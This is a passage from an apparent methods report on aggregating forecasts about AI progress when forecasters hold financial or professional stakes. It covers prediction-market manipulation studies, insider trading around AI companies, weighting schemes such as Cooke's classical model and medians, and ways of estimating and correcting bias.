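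A prediction market corrects for forecasters' bias only if some traders don't share the bias, notice the error and have money to bet against it. If every trader is sincerely too optimistic, nobody will see a mistake to profit from.

### Manipulation in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested whether traders with a stake in the price make a market less accurate in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006). Participants traded an asset whose value they didn't know, and each had a clue that ruled out one possible value. In some sessions, half of the traders also earned more if the price was high. These traders offered higher prices, but the others became more willing to sell to them, and the final prices were no less accurate.

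Later experiments are less reassuring. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, by Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), found that determined manipulators with plenty of money could ruin a market's accuracy and mislead people who relied on its prices. It is also unclear how well such markets work without manipulators. The 2006 experiment built on a 1988 design by Plott and Sunder, and *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a larger replication of the 1988 study largely failed. Markets with a different set of features did combine traders' information well.

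### Election markets

Markets on real elections are a harder test, because partisans have strong reasons to make their candidate look popular. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) studied three of them in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*. In New York between 1880 and 1944, party officials openly bet large sums on their own candidates. Newspapers often accused them of manipulation, but the price changes around those accusations mostly faded within days.

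On October 15, 2004, one trader on the TradeSports exchange drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in a few minutes. The price recovered in less than an hour. The attack cost about $20,000 and was covered in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000, so someone with a report stake might consider it worth the money.

Rhode and Strumpf also ran their own experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, during the 2000 presidential race. They made 11 trades worth $3,116, about 2% of all the money traded, and used a digit of the Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to buy. The trades moved prices by about 4% on average. Half the effect disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. The effect lasted about a day when they traded in two linked markets at once, as someone with inside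 information would.

### Random pushes on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. In each of 817 markets, 103 of them about AI, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. This created a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets, which would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

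It was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. A 5-point push from 50% is a shift of 0.2 in log-odds, which is the starting guess for the effect of a strong outcome stake. More than half of a bias that size therefore remained after two months. Each push cost at most about $2 in Manifold's own currency, which users at the time could convert only into donations to charity.

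The researchers repeated the test on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. This time they pushed prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The initial gap of 8 points fell to 4.6 after six days.

Rasooly and Rozzi think that traders partly learn from the price, so a small and plausible push to the price changes what they believe. After a week, traders had undone 47% of the push if the same question was also on Metaculus, which gave them other evidence, and 23% if it wasn't, though that difference could be due to chance. They had undone 33% in markets with an above-average number of traders and 17% in the rest.

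These results fit the election studies better than they seem to. Presidential markets attract many traders who also read the polls, and 11 trades are too few to detect a small lasting effect. Most AI contracts are more like the Manifold markets than the presidential ones. The experiment also excluded questions resolving after 2025, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that very long-term markets may be easier to move.

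Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even when no manipulation occurs. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), people who had to make decisions from market prices made worse ones when they suspected manipulation, because they ignored useful information.

### Inside information at AI companies

In early 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the original *Wired* report, which also describes an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales. The firm flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, all connected with OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Unusual Whales looked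 for signs such as new accounts and large bets, so some of the 77 positions may have belonged to lucky outsiders.

In December 2025, four accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, raised suspicions of insider trading by making more than $13,000 on bets that OpenAI would release a model by December 13, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google employee with using inside information to make over $1 million from bets on what people were searching for, ABC News reported in *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

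Trades on inside information can make a price more accurate. If an employee knows that a model will come out on Thursday and buys until the price reaches 95%, everyone who sees the price learns that a Thursday release is likely. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended insiders' bets on these grounds, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But the employee is breaking a duty to the company and taking money from people who couldn't have known.

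Traders without inside information may stop trading if they expect to lose money to insiders. Suppose an outsider thinks an event has a 40% chance and offers to sell "yes" contracts, which pay $1 if the event happens, at 45 cents. The seller expects to make 5 cents on each sale to another outsider. An insider buys only when the event is certain, and the seller loses 55 cents. If more than one buyer in twelve is an insider, the seller loses money on average and would do better to leave. A market without outsiders is less accurate when no insider knows the answer.

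Insiders also help only with short-term questions, since nobody has inside information about whether AGI will exist in 2045.

The exchanges have become stricter. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 Polymarket banned trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips and betting by anyone able to influence the outcome. Its rival Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first quarter of 2026. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a new rule from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities, under a reporting system that starts on January 29, 2027. Aggregators will still not see whose trades set a price, so no register of stakes can cover a market's traders.

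Parisi, in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*, puts total trading on Kalshi and Polymarket at tens of billions of dollars a month, and Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counts $2.7 billion on the 2026 US elections. But a single AI contract may have only a few dozen traders, so the aggregator has to look up the number of traders and the volume for each contract.

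### Shareholders who hedge

People who own AI shares can use a prediction market as insurance, just as they can use an accuracy payment. The shareholder in the previous section, who believed the probability was 50% but was best off reporting 25%, would sell "yes" contracts at any price above 25 cents.

Other traders will buy some of these contracts, but they won't take unlimited risk to correct the price. Suppose every trader believes the probability is 50%. Together, the shareholders in the market will have $300 million if the event happens and $100 million if it doesn't, while the other traders will have $900 million either way. If an extra dollar's value is again inversely proportional to wealth, the market odds equal the believed odds times the ratio of all traders' total wealth without the event to their total wealth with it. That ratio is 1,000/1,200, so the price is about 45 cents,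 a shift of −0.18 in log-odds, even though every trader is honest and well informed.

Hedging can also raise a price. A programmer who expects AGI to end their career might buy "yes" contracts as insurance. People in experiments hedge much less than theory predicts, so the effect may be small, but the aggregator can't be sure of its direction.

### Contracts that take decades to pay

Long contracts tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract on AGI pays out at the end of 2045, and safe bonds return 4% a year. A dollar paid in 19 years is worth about 47 cents today, so someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance will pay at most 24 cents for either a "yes" or a "no" contract. Because the two prices add up to a dollar, that person won't buy either contract while "yes" costs between 24 and 76 cents.

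This person therefore has no reason to trade at any price between 24 and 76 cents, so a large error can last for years. For a contract that pays in one year, the range is only 48 to 52 cents. Some exchanges solve the problem by paying interest on the money traders have committed.

### Bets on catastrophe

Like an accuracy payment, a contract on human extinction can't reward the people who were right, so its price will be close to zero.

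A partial answer is to pay the worried person in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone. If AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky can spend the money before any catastrophe, and Caplan gets a good return if the world survives.

If interest rates were zero, someone interested only in the money would take this bet only if they put the chance of catastrophe above 50%. But the bet is also a 13-year loan. Someone who could earn 2% a year above inflation on the $100 would have about $129 by 2030, and would gain on average if they put the chance above 35%. At 5% a year, the threshold falls to about 6%.

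The bet therefore depends as much on what each side can do with the money as on what they believe about AI. The worried person also has to be able to pay in 2030. Setting aside the $200 as security would guarantee payment but defeat the purpose, since they couldn't spend it before the catastrophe. Each bet also gives only a rough upper or lower limit on one person's probability.

### When to include a price

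A market price is worth including in the aggregate when the contract resolves soon, many people trade it, and traders have other evidence to compare the price with.

| Contract | Main problem | Include the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Release date of a model in the next few months | Insider trading, which may improve accuracy | Yes |
| Benchmark score in about a year | Few traders | Yes, if trading is active and other estimates exist |
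| AGI by 2045 | Money tied up, hedging and slow correction | No |
| Human extinction | Winners can't collect | No |

Prices below about 10% need careful interpretation, even for short contracts. In the old New York betting markets, underdogs won less often than their odds implied, and candidates priced below 30% almost always lost. A price of 5 cents on an unlikely AI event may likewise be too high.

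The aggregator should average the price over several weeks, which removes most of the effect of a brief attack like the one on TradeSports, but not the effect of a push that lasts for months. Since the traders' stakes are unknown and may pull in either direction, the aggregator should widen the range around the price instead of shifting the price itself. Asking panelists whether they looked at the market before answering also helps. If most did, their forecasts already reflect the price, and adding it again would count the same evidence twice.

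## Deciding whose forecasts count and how much

Once the forecasts are in, the aggregator has to decide how much weight each one gets. In log-odds, the aggregate is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the log-odds of forecaster i's answer and the weights add up to 1. If a stake has shifted each answer by bᵢ, the aggregate is off by w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ. Weighting therefore helps only when panelists differ in their bias. If everyone leans upward by 0.2, so does the aggregate, whatever the weights. The simplest weighting schemes need only the register of stakes, and the most demanding need dozens of resolved questions.

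### Excluding people with a stake

Exclusion gives a weight of zero to anyone with a serious stake. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, uses a refined version when it judges which substances can cause cancer. In the preamble to its reports, IARC (2019) reserves the final evaluation for a working group of experts without conflicts of interest. Experts who have a conflict but know something essential can attend as "Invited Specialists". They join the discussions and may help write the section on how people are exposed to the substance, but they can't write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.

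Prospective participants declare their financial interests, jobs, research funding and any public positions on the subject before IARC invites them. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their interests, so that outsiders can report anything missing.

Some critics think IARC excludes the wrong people. The American Chemistry Council (2018), whose members sell some of the substances under review, asked IARC to consider experts from all sectors, subject to strict conflict rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, accuses IARC of bias against industry and of failing to police ideological, professional and publishing conflicts. IARC does ask about public positions on its form, so the disagreement is partly about how strictly it applies the form. But most of the working group members who make the evaluation have published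 research on the substances or on exposure to them, so they can have a stake in their own earlier results. IARC trusts the great majority to be objective about that research.

Excluding only people with money at stake could make an AI forecasting panel more biased. Suppose 20 shareholders lean upward by 0.2 in log-odds, 20 well-known skeptics lean downward by 0.2, and 20 other people don't lean either way. The average of all 60 is unbiased, but removing the shareholders shifts it by −0.1.

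Excluding forecasters with stakes also loses knowledge, because the people closest to the work often have the largest stakes. On the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, dropping the experts would have left only the superforecasters' less accurate answers. Arieli and colleagues give an extreme example in which each of two experts knows whether a different statement is true, and an event happens if and only if exactly one of the statements is true. If each statement is equally likely to be true or false, each expert can only forecast 50%. A short conversation would give them the answer, but no weighting of their two forecasts can recover it.

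That is a good reason to copy IARC's use of Invited Specialists. Company staff could brief an AI panel on what their systems can do, answer questions, and leave before the panelists forecast. They could also slant the briefing, and the coin-jar experiments suggest that listeners wouldn't correct for the slant enough. The aggregator should therefore collect forecasts both before and after the briefing.

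### Medians and trimmed means

A median works even if the aggregator doesn't know who is biased, as long as the biased forecasters are a minority. A trimmed mean works similarly, by dropping a fixed number of the highest and lowest forecasts and averaging the rest.

Suppose the true forecasts of 11 people are 10%, 12%, 14% and so on up to 30%, but some report 60% to please an employer. In the table, when three people exaggerate, their true forecasts are 14%, 20% and 26%. When seven exaggerate, the honest answers are 12%, 18%, 22% and 28%.

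| People reporting 60% | Mean | Trimmed mean, dropping three at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Three | 31% | 24% | 24% |
| Seven | 45% | 54% | 60% |

If the three exaggerators said 99% instead, the median would still be 24%, while the mean would rise to 42%. But if exaggerators are the majority, the median is their answer, and the ordinary mean does better.

The median gives little protection against small biases. On the Millennium Prize question, the experts' forecasts had a standard deviation of about 1.6 in log-odds. If 30% of a large panel with that spread had forecasts biased upward by 0.2 in log-odds, the mean and the median would both shift by about 0.06. The median therefore helps against strategic reporting, which can be extreme, but not against motivated reasoning of the size seen in the laboratory.

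Medians reduce noise. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. But medians and trimmed means give little weight to extreme forecasts, even when the people who made them know more. On the Millennium Prize question, dropping the highest and lowest tenths of the panel's forecasts would have removed those of the experts who came closest.

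### Equal weight for each stake group

The aggregator can group panelists by the direction of their expected bias, average the forecasts within each group, and then average the group averages, so that the largest group doesn't dominate. With G groups, each member of a group of size m gets a weight of 1/(G × m).

In the first section's example, 70 people leaned upward by 0.5 and 30 leaned downward by 0.5, so the average was 0.2 too high. Giving each group half of the weight removes that error, but only because the two biases are equally large. If the smaller group leaned downward by only 0.1, the equally weighted aggregate would still be 0.2 too high.

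Grouping forecasters by job instead of by the direction of their bias can leave some of that bias in the aggregate. Suppose company staff, fund managers and safety researchers all lean upward by 0.2, and skeptics lean downward by 0.2. Weighting these four groups equally leaves an error of +0.1, whereas combining the first three into one group and weighting the two resulting groups equally leaves none. The aggregator should also define the groups before seeing any forecasts, because splitting a group in two increases its total weight.

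Giving a small group a large weight adds noise. Suppose 90 people lean upward, 10 lean downward, and each person's independent noise has a standard deviation of 1.0. Weighting the two groups equally, instead of weighting each person equally, raises the noise in the aggregate from 0.10 to 0.17. This is worthwhile if the biases are 0.5 in each direction, since the typical error falls from 0.41 to 0.17. If the biases are only 0.2, the error barely falls, from 0.19 to 0.17. If there is no bias, the error rises from 0.10 to 0.17.

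Weighting some groups more than others may not change the combined forecast much. In the survey of AI's economic effects by Karger and colleagues, forecasts differed much less between groups than within them. The survey grouped people by occupation, though, and people with the same job can have very different stakes.

### How many independent forecasters a group is worth

Colleagues read the same papers and see the same demonstrations, so they tend to be wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, the average of n forecasts is only as precise as the average of

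n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty people with ρ = 0.3 count as 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding more of the same people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Correlation between forecasters' errors greatly widens the published range. If 20 forecasters average 20% and each has noise of 1.0 in log-odds, the 95% range is 14% to 28% when their errors are independent and 7% to 44% when the correlation is ρ = 0.3.

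The formula also supports giving groups similar weights even when their sizes are very different. Suppose a panel has 80 company employees and 5 economists, and errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between the groups. The employees count as 3.2 independent forecasters and the economists as 2.3. The most precise unbiased combination therefore gives the employees 59% of the weight, whereas weighting every forecaster equally would give them 94%.

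Estimating ρ requires resolved questions, because it measures the correlation between forecasters' errors. The correlation between their forecasts can't be used instead, because two excellent forecasters will agree mostly by being right. Without resolved questions, the aggregator can try several values of ρ, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and see how much the range changes. A bias that is the same on every question won't show up in ρ, since a correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together.

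### Weights from track records

Once enough questions have resolved, the aggregator can give more weight to forecasters who have been accurate. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Researchers have used it to forecast volcanic hazards and the melting of ice sheets. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure.

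Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers and they don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three figures, which they should think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

The three figures create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst finds the share s that actually landed in each bin, compares it with the expected share p, and adds up the results over the four bins:

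T = 2N × Σ s·ln(s/p)

N is the number of calibration questions. T is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table below gives the scores of four imaginary experts who forecast 20 AI benchmark results.

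| Expert | Below the low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Slightly optimistic | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Very optimistic | 3 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Overconfident | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

The slightly optimistic expert has a bias close to the 0.2 that the laboratory experiments suggest. A bias that size would put 55% of the true values, or 11 out of 20, below the expert's middle figure. The calibration score can reveal a strong bias, but it barely detects one of the size the aggregator has most reason to expect.

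Experts also get an information score, which is higher when their ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions of interest.

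Calibration affects this product far more than information does. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that, across 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's in the same study. One person can end up with all the weight, in which case the aggregate takes on all of that person's bias.

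### How well Cooke's method works

In 44 of 45 early studies, Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that these comparisons measured success with the method's own formula and tested the weights on the same questions used to set them.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on new questions by removing one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights and applying them to the missing question. Cooke's weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that this test is unfair because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong. Cooke set the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, and they won 20 times out of 26.

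The largest test, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), covers 49 studies with 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom failed a standard calibration test. When the researchers set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 studies. Cooke has a stake in these results, but the data are public.

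Success was still measured with the method's own formula. The same article also compares how far each combined best guess was from the truth. Averaging the experts' middle figures gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with Cooke's weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for full distributions, and Cooke's weights reduced the error by only about another 12%.

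Experts do seem to differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by luck. By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration would have exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. However, in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) found in 6,761 forecasts that differences between questions accounted for more of the variation than differences between experts.

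The weights can also be unstable. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights, leaving out each possible set of three questions in turn. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that equal weights avoid this kind of uncertainty.

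Track records are most useful when some panelists are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's method with language models as the experts. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but it became fragile when unreliable ones were included. On a carefully chosen panel, the gain from weighting forecasters by track record may not be worth the extra work.

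Calibration questions, like forecasters, can be correlated. Calleo estimates that in three studies of conflict and economics, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The usual calibration score doesn't account for this. In simulations, a test using that score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

Results on AI benchmarks are especially likely to be correlated, as the four in the 2022 tournament were. After a year of surprisingly fast progress, the people who gave the highest forecasts may score best on all 20 of a set of benchmark questions, whether they had good information or a stake in optimism. The aggregator should choose questions from several areas and more than one year.

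### From short-range accuracy to long-range forecasts

There is little evidence on whether forecasters who are accurate on short-range questions are also accurate on long-range ones, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2045, partly because many old long-range forecasts were too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy points out.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few direct tests. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances of geopolitical changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were more accurate about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not about which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise gave no advantage in the short-range forecasts. This suggests that a short-range advantage can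 last, at least on the same topic. But the samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think, and the researchers chose things that, unlike AI, change slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants' short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. The most and least accurate participants disagreed about extinction in much the same way, so weighting by accuracy would probably have barely changed the aggregate.

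### Experts who want more weight

Weighting forecasters gives them a new stake in what they report, because a higher weight brings influence and reputation. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give the example of FiveThirtyEight, a US website that rated pollsters and gave the better ones more weight in its election forecasts. A pollster with a low rating could lose business.

If experts are honest, an aggregator who updates the experts' weights after every outcome can eventually do almost as well as the best expert. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that this guarantee fails when experts care about their weight and the aggregator measures error by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Their best method for that case guarantees only an expected error of at most about 2.62 times the best expert's. With the quadratic score, experts have no reason to misreport and the original guarantee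 holds, so an aggregator who weights probability forecasts by past accuracy should use that score.

Cooke's calibration score doesn't have this property. Suppose an expert's ranges are so wide that all 20 true values will fall inside them, ten on each side of the middle figure. The calibration score is then 0.24, but the expert can raise it to 1 by deliberately making one range far too high and another far too low.

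Cooke defends the method by comparing two imaginary weather forecasters who give the same 1,000 probabilities of rain. For the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never rains when it is below. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets the better quadratic score. This defense is weak, since anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would rather listen to the second forecaster.

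Even the quadratic score can't stop experts from building up weight to misuse later, because the proofs assume that experts want weight for its own sake. A company employee could forecast benchmarks honestly for two years, earn a high weight, and then use it to push up the forecast for AGI. The aggregator can limit the damage by capping the total weight of each stake group.

### Choosing a scheme

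The table counts groups by the direction of their expected bias. Its threshold of 20 resolved questions is a rule of thumb. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined used 7 to 17 calibration questions, and AI questions need more because they are so often correlated. "Short-range" means questions similar to those that have already resolved. In every case, chief executives and others who can't answer anonymously should brief the panel instead of forecasting.

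| Stake groups | Resolved questions | Confidence about the direction of bias | Short-range questions | Long-range questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Fewer than 20 | High or low | Median | Median, which leaves the shared bias in place |
| One | 20 or more | High or low | Track-record weights | Median, which leaves the shared bias in place |
| Two or more | Fewer than 20 | Low | Median | Median, with a range based on the effective number of forecasters |
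| Two or more | Fewer than 20 | High | Equal weight for each group | Equal weight for each group |
| Two or more | 20 or more | Low | Track-record weights | Median, with a range based on the effective number of forecasters |
| Two or more | 20 or more | High | Track-record weights, with no group above half of the total | Equal weight for each group |

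## Estimating a bias and subtracting it

Instead of giving a biased forecast less weight, an aggregator can adjust the forecast itself. Suppose a company employee says 30%, and the aggregator thinks the employee's equity has raised this answer by 0.2 in log-odds. Halving the employee's weight would halve the bias they add to the aggregate, but it would also halve the influence of whatever they know. Subtracting 0.2 from the log-odds lowers the forecast to 26% and leaves the employee's weight unchanged.

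Medical researchers have tried both approaches when combining studies of uneven quality. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a weighting scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives a weight of 1 to randomized trials, 0.5 to studies based on patient registries, and 0.2 to case series, which have no comparison group. The scheme assumes that any bias left in the studies is zero on average. If most case series err in the same direction, giving them less weight reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

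### Why a survey alone cannot reveal β

The first section's model had no term for knowledge. Adding one gives, in log-odds,

report = level + β × stake + γ × knowledge + noise

The level is specific to each question and is the forecast a careful outsider with no stake would give. Stake is 1 for someone with a large holding in AI companies and 0 for someone with none. Knowledge is 1 for someone who works with unreleased models and 0 for an outsider. The aggregator wants to remove β × stake and keep γ × knowledge.

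Suppose outsiders average 20% and company staff average 29%, a gap of about 0.5 in log-odds. If everyone on the staff has both the stake and the knowledge, the gap equals the effect of the stake (β) plus the effect of the knowledge (γ), and many pairs of values fit it equally well.

| β (stake) | γ (knowledge) | Staff forecast after removing the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 25% |
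| 0 | 0.5 | 29% |

Surveying another 10,000 employees would measure the gap more precisely but would not help to divide it.

In practice, some people have only the knowledge or only the stake. If r is the correlation between stake and knowledge across the panel, the variance of the estimate of β is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. At r = 0.9 that factor is 5.3, so the aggregator needs about five times as many forecasters for the same precision. An outside evaluator who tests unreleased models but owns no shares is therefore especially useful on a panel. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, and including their staff on the panel would also make β easier to estimate.

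Theory offers little help so far. Robust aggregation is the study of rules for combining forecasts without knowing what evidence the experts had. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists biased experts, and experts who want to influence the result, among the field's open questions.

### Comparisons that separate stake from knowledge

Once questions resolve, the effect of a stake can be separated from the effect of knowledge. Suppose that "yes" always means faster progress. Knowledge raises forecasts on questions that resolve "yes" and lowers them on questions that resolve "no", while a stake in fast progress raises both. Suppose also that staff forecasts are 0.7 above outsiders' on questions that resolve "yes" but 0.3 below on questions that resolve "no". If knowledge moves forecasts equally far in both directions, the effect of the stake, β, is (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2 and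 the effect of knowledge, γ, is (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5.

Progress was faster than expected on all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, so they can't provide this comparison. The experts' forecasts were on average about 1.2 higher in log-odds than the superforecasters', but we can't tell from these questions whether they would also have been higher if progress had been slower than expected.

A group's average error is not an estimate of β either, because it can include bias that doesn't come from stakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) calculated this error for three language models by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Language models don't own shares, so their bias must have another source, and human forecasters may have the same kind of bias.

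Following one person over time removes differences in temperament. But someone who joins an AI company gains a stake and inside knowledge together, so the change in their forecast is again β + γ. Someone who sells their shares but stays in the job loses only the stake. Comparing their forecasts before and after the sale may still understate β if the habit of biased forecasting outlasts the incentive, as it seems to have done among the analysts who stayed at their banks after the 2003 settlement.

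Researchers could also ask questions that need the same knowledge but carry no stake, such as whether AI will beat the best human players of an obscure board game by next year. The answer would hardly move a share price. If staff are 0.5 above outsiders on a question with a stake and 0.3 above on a matching question without one, the estimate of β is 0.2. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this method. In its model, an adviser and a user disagree in only one respect, and under certain assumptions the adviser distorts only the disputed part and reveals everything else exactly. But the adviser in the model distorts strategically, whereas an employee who is sincerely excited about AI might be optimistic about board games too. The comparison would then count some of that bias as knowledge.

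Finally, a researcher can compare colleagues who have the same job but very different amounts of equity, for instance because the share price jumped between their job offers. Their knowledge should be similar, so a link between equity and forecasts would suggest that the stake affects the forecasts. The comparison should use the equity originally granted, because people's expectations partly determine how much they keep.

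### Updating the estimate

None of these comparisons is likely to be precise, so the aggregator should combine the result with evidence from elsewhere. Suppose that evidence from other fields suggests that β is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. This invented figure is higher than the laboratory estimate of 0.2, to allow for stakes that are larger and last longer. Suppose also that resolved AI questions give an estimate of 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2. If both uncertainties are roughly normal, the aggregator weights each estimate by one over its variance:

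β = (0.4/0.3² + 0.1/0.2²) / (1/0.3² + 1/0.2²) = 6.94/36.1 ≈ 0.19

The standard deviation of the combined estimate is 1/√36.1, or about 0.17. The AI evidence gets 69% of the weight because it is more precise. Subtracting the combined estimate of the bias turns a forecast of 30% into 26%. The 95% range for β runs from −0.13 to 0.52, so the corrected forecast could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 33%.

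The result depends on the starting estimate and on how well the resolved questions represent the question of interest. Stakes seem to matter more on distant questions, so a bias estimated from questions about next year's benchmarks may not apply to AGI. The last row of the table allows for this by adding a standard deviation of 0.3 to the uncertainty of the AI evidence.

| Starting estimate | Estimate from resolved AI questions | Combined estimate |
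|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (SD 0.3) | 0.1 (SE 0.2) | 0.19 (SD 0.17) |
| 0.2 (SD 0.3) | 0.1 (SE 0.2) | 0.13 (SD 0.17) |
| 0.4 (SD 0.3) | 0.1 (SE 0.36, for use on AGI) | 0.28 (SD 0.23) |

A correction in the right direction helps if it is less than twice the true bias, and makes the forecast worse if it is more. With the combined estimate in the first row, the typical error from bias is 0.25 if the aggregator does nothing and 0.17 if they subtract 0.19. Subtracting the full starting estimate of 0.4 would leave an error of 0.27, slightly worse than no correction.

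### The BIN model

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a more complete way to learn from resolved questions. Their BIN model divides forecasting error into bias, information and noise. They illustrate these parts with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

- A forecaster with no further information should say 25%.
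- Someone who learns the result of the first toss says 0% or 50%. These answers still average 25%, and they vary because the forecaster has information.
- Someone who learns the first toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0% or 60%. The average is 30%, which is too high, so this forecaster is biased.
- Someone who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also says 0% or 50%, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. It is noise.

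For real events, the model imagines a hidden quantity Z, the sum of all the signals for and against the event. Z has a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression R of Z. Then

bias = mean of R − mean of Z

information = covariance of R and Z

noise = variance of R − information

Information runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect foresight). The forecaster reports Φ(R/√(1 − information)), where Φ converts a value on the normal scale into a probability.

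Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. The table compares untrained individuals with superforecasters on the same 140 questions, 30 days before each one resolved.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the individuals' Brier score that the difference explains |
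|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 24% |

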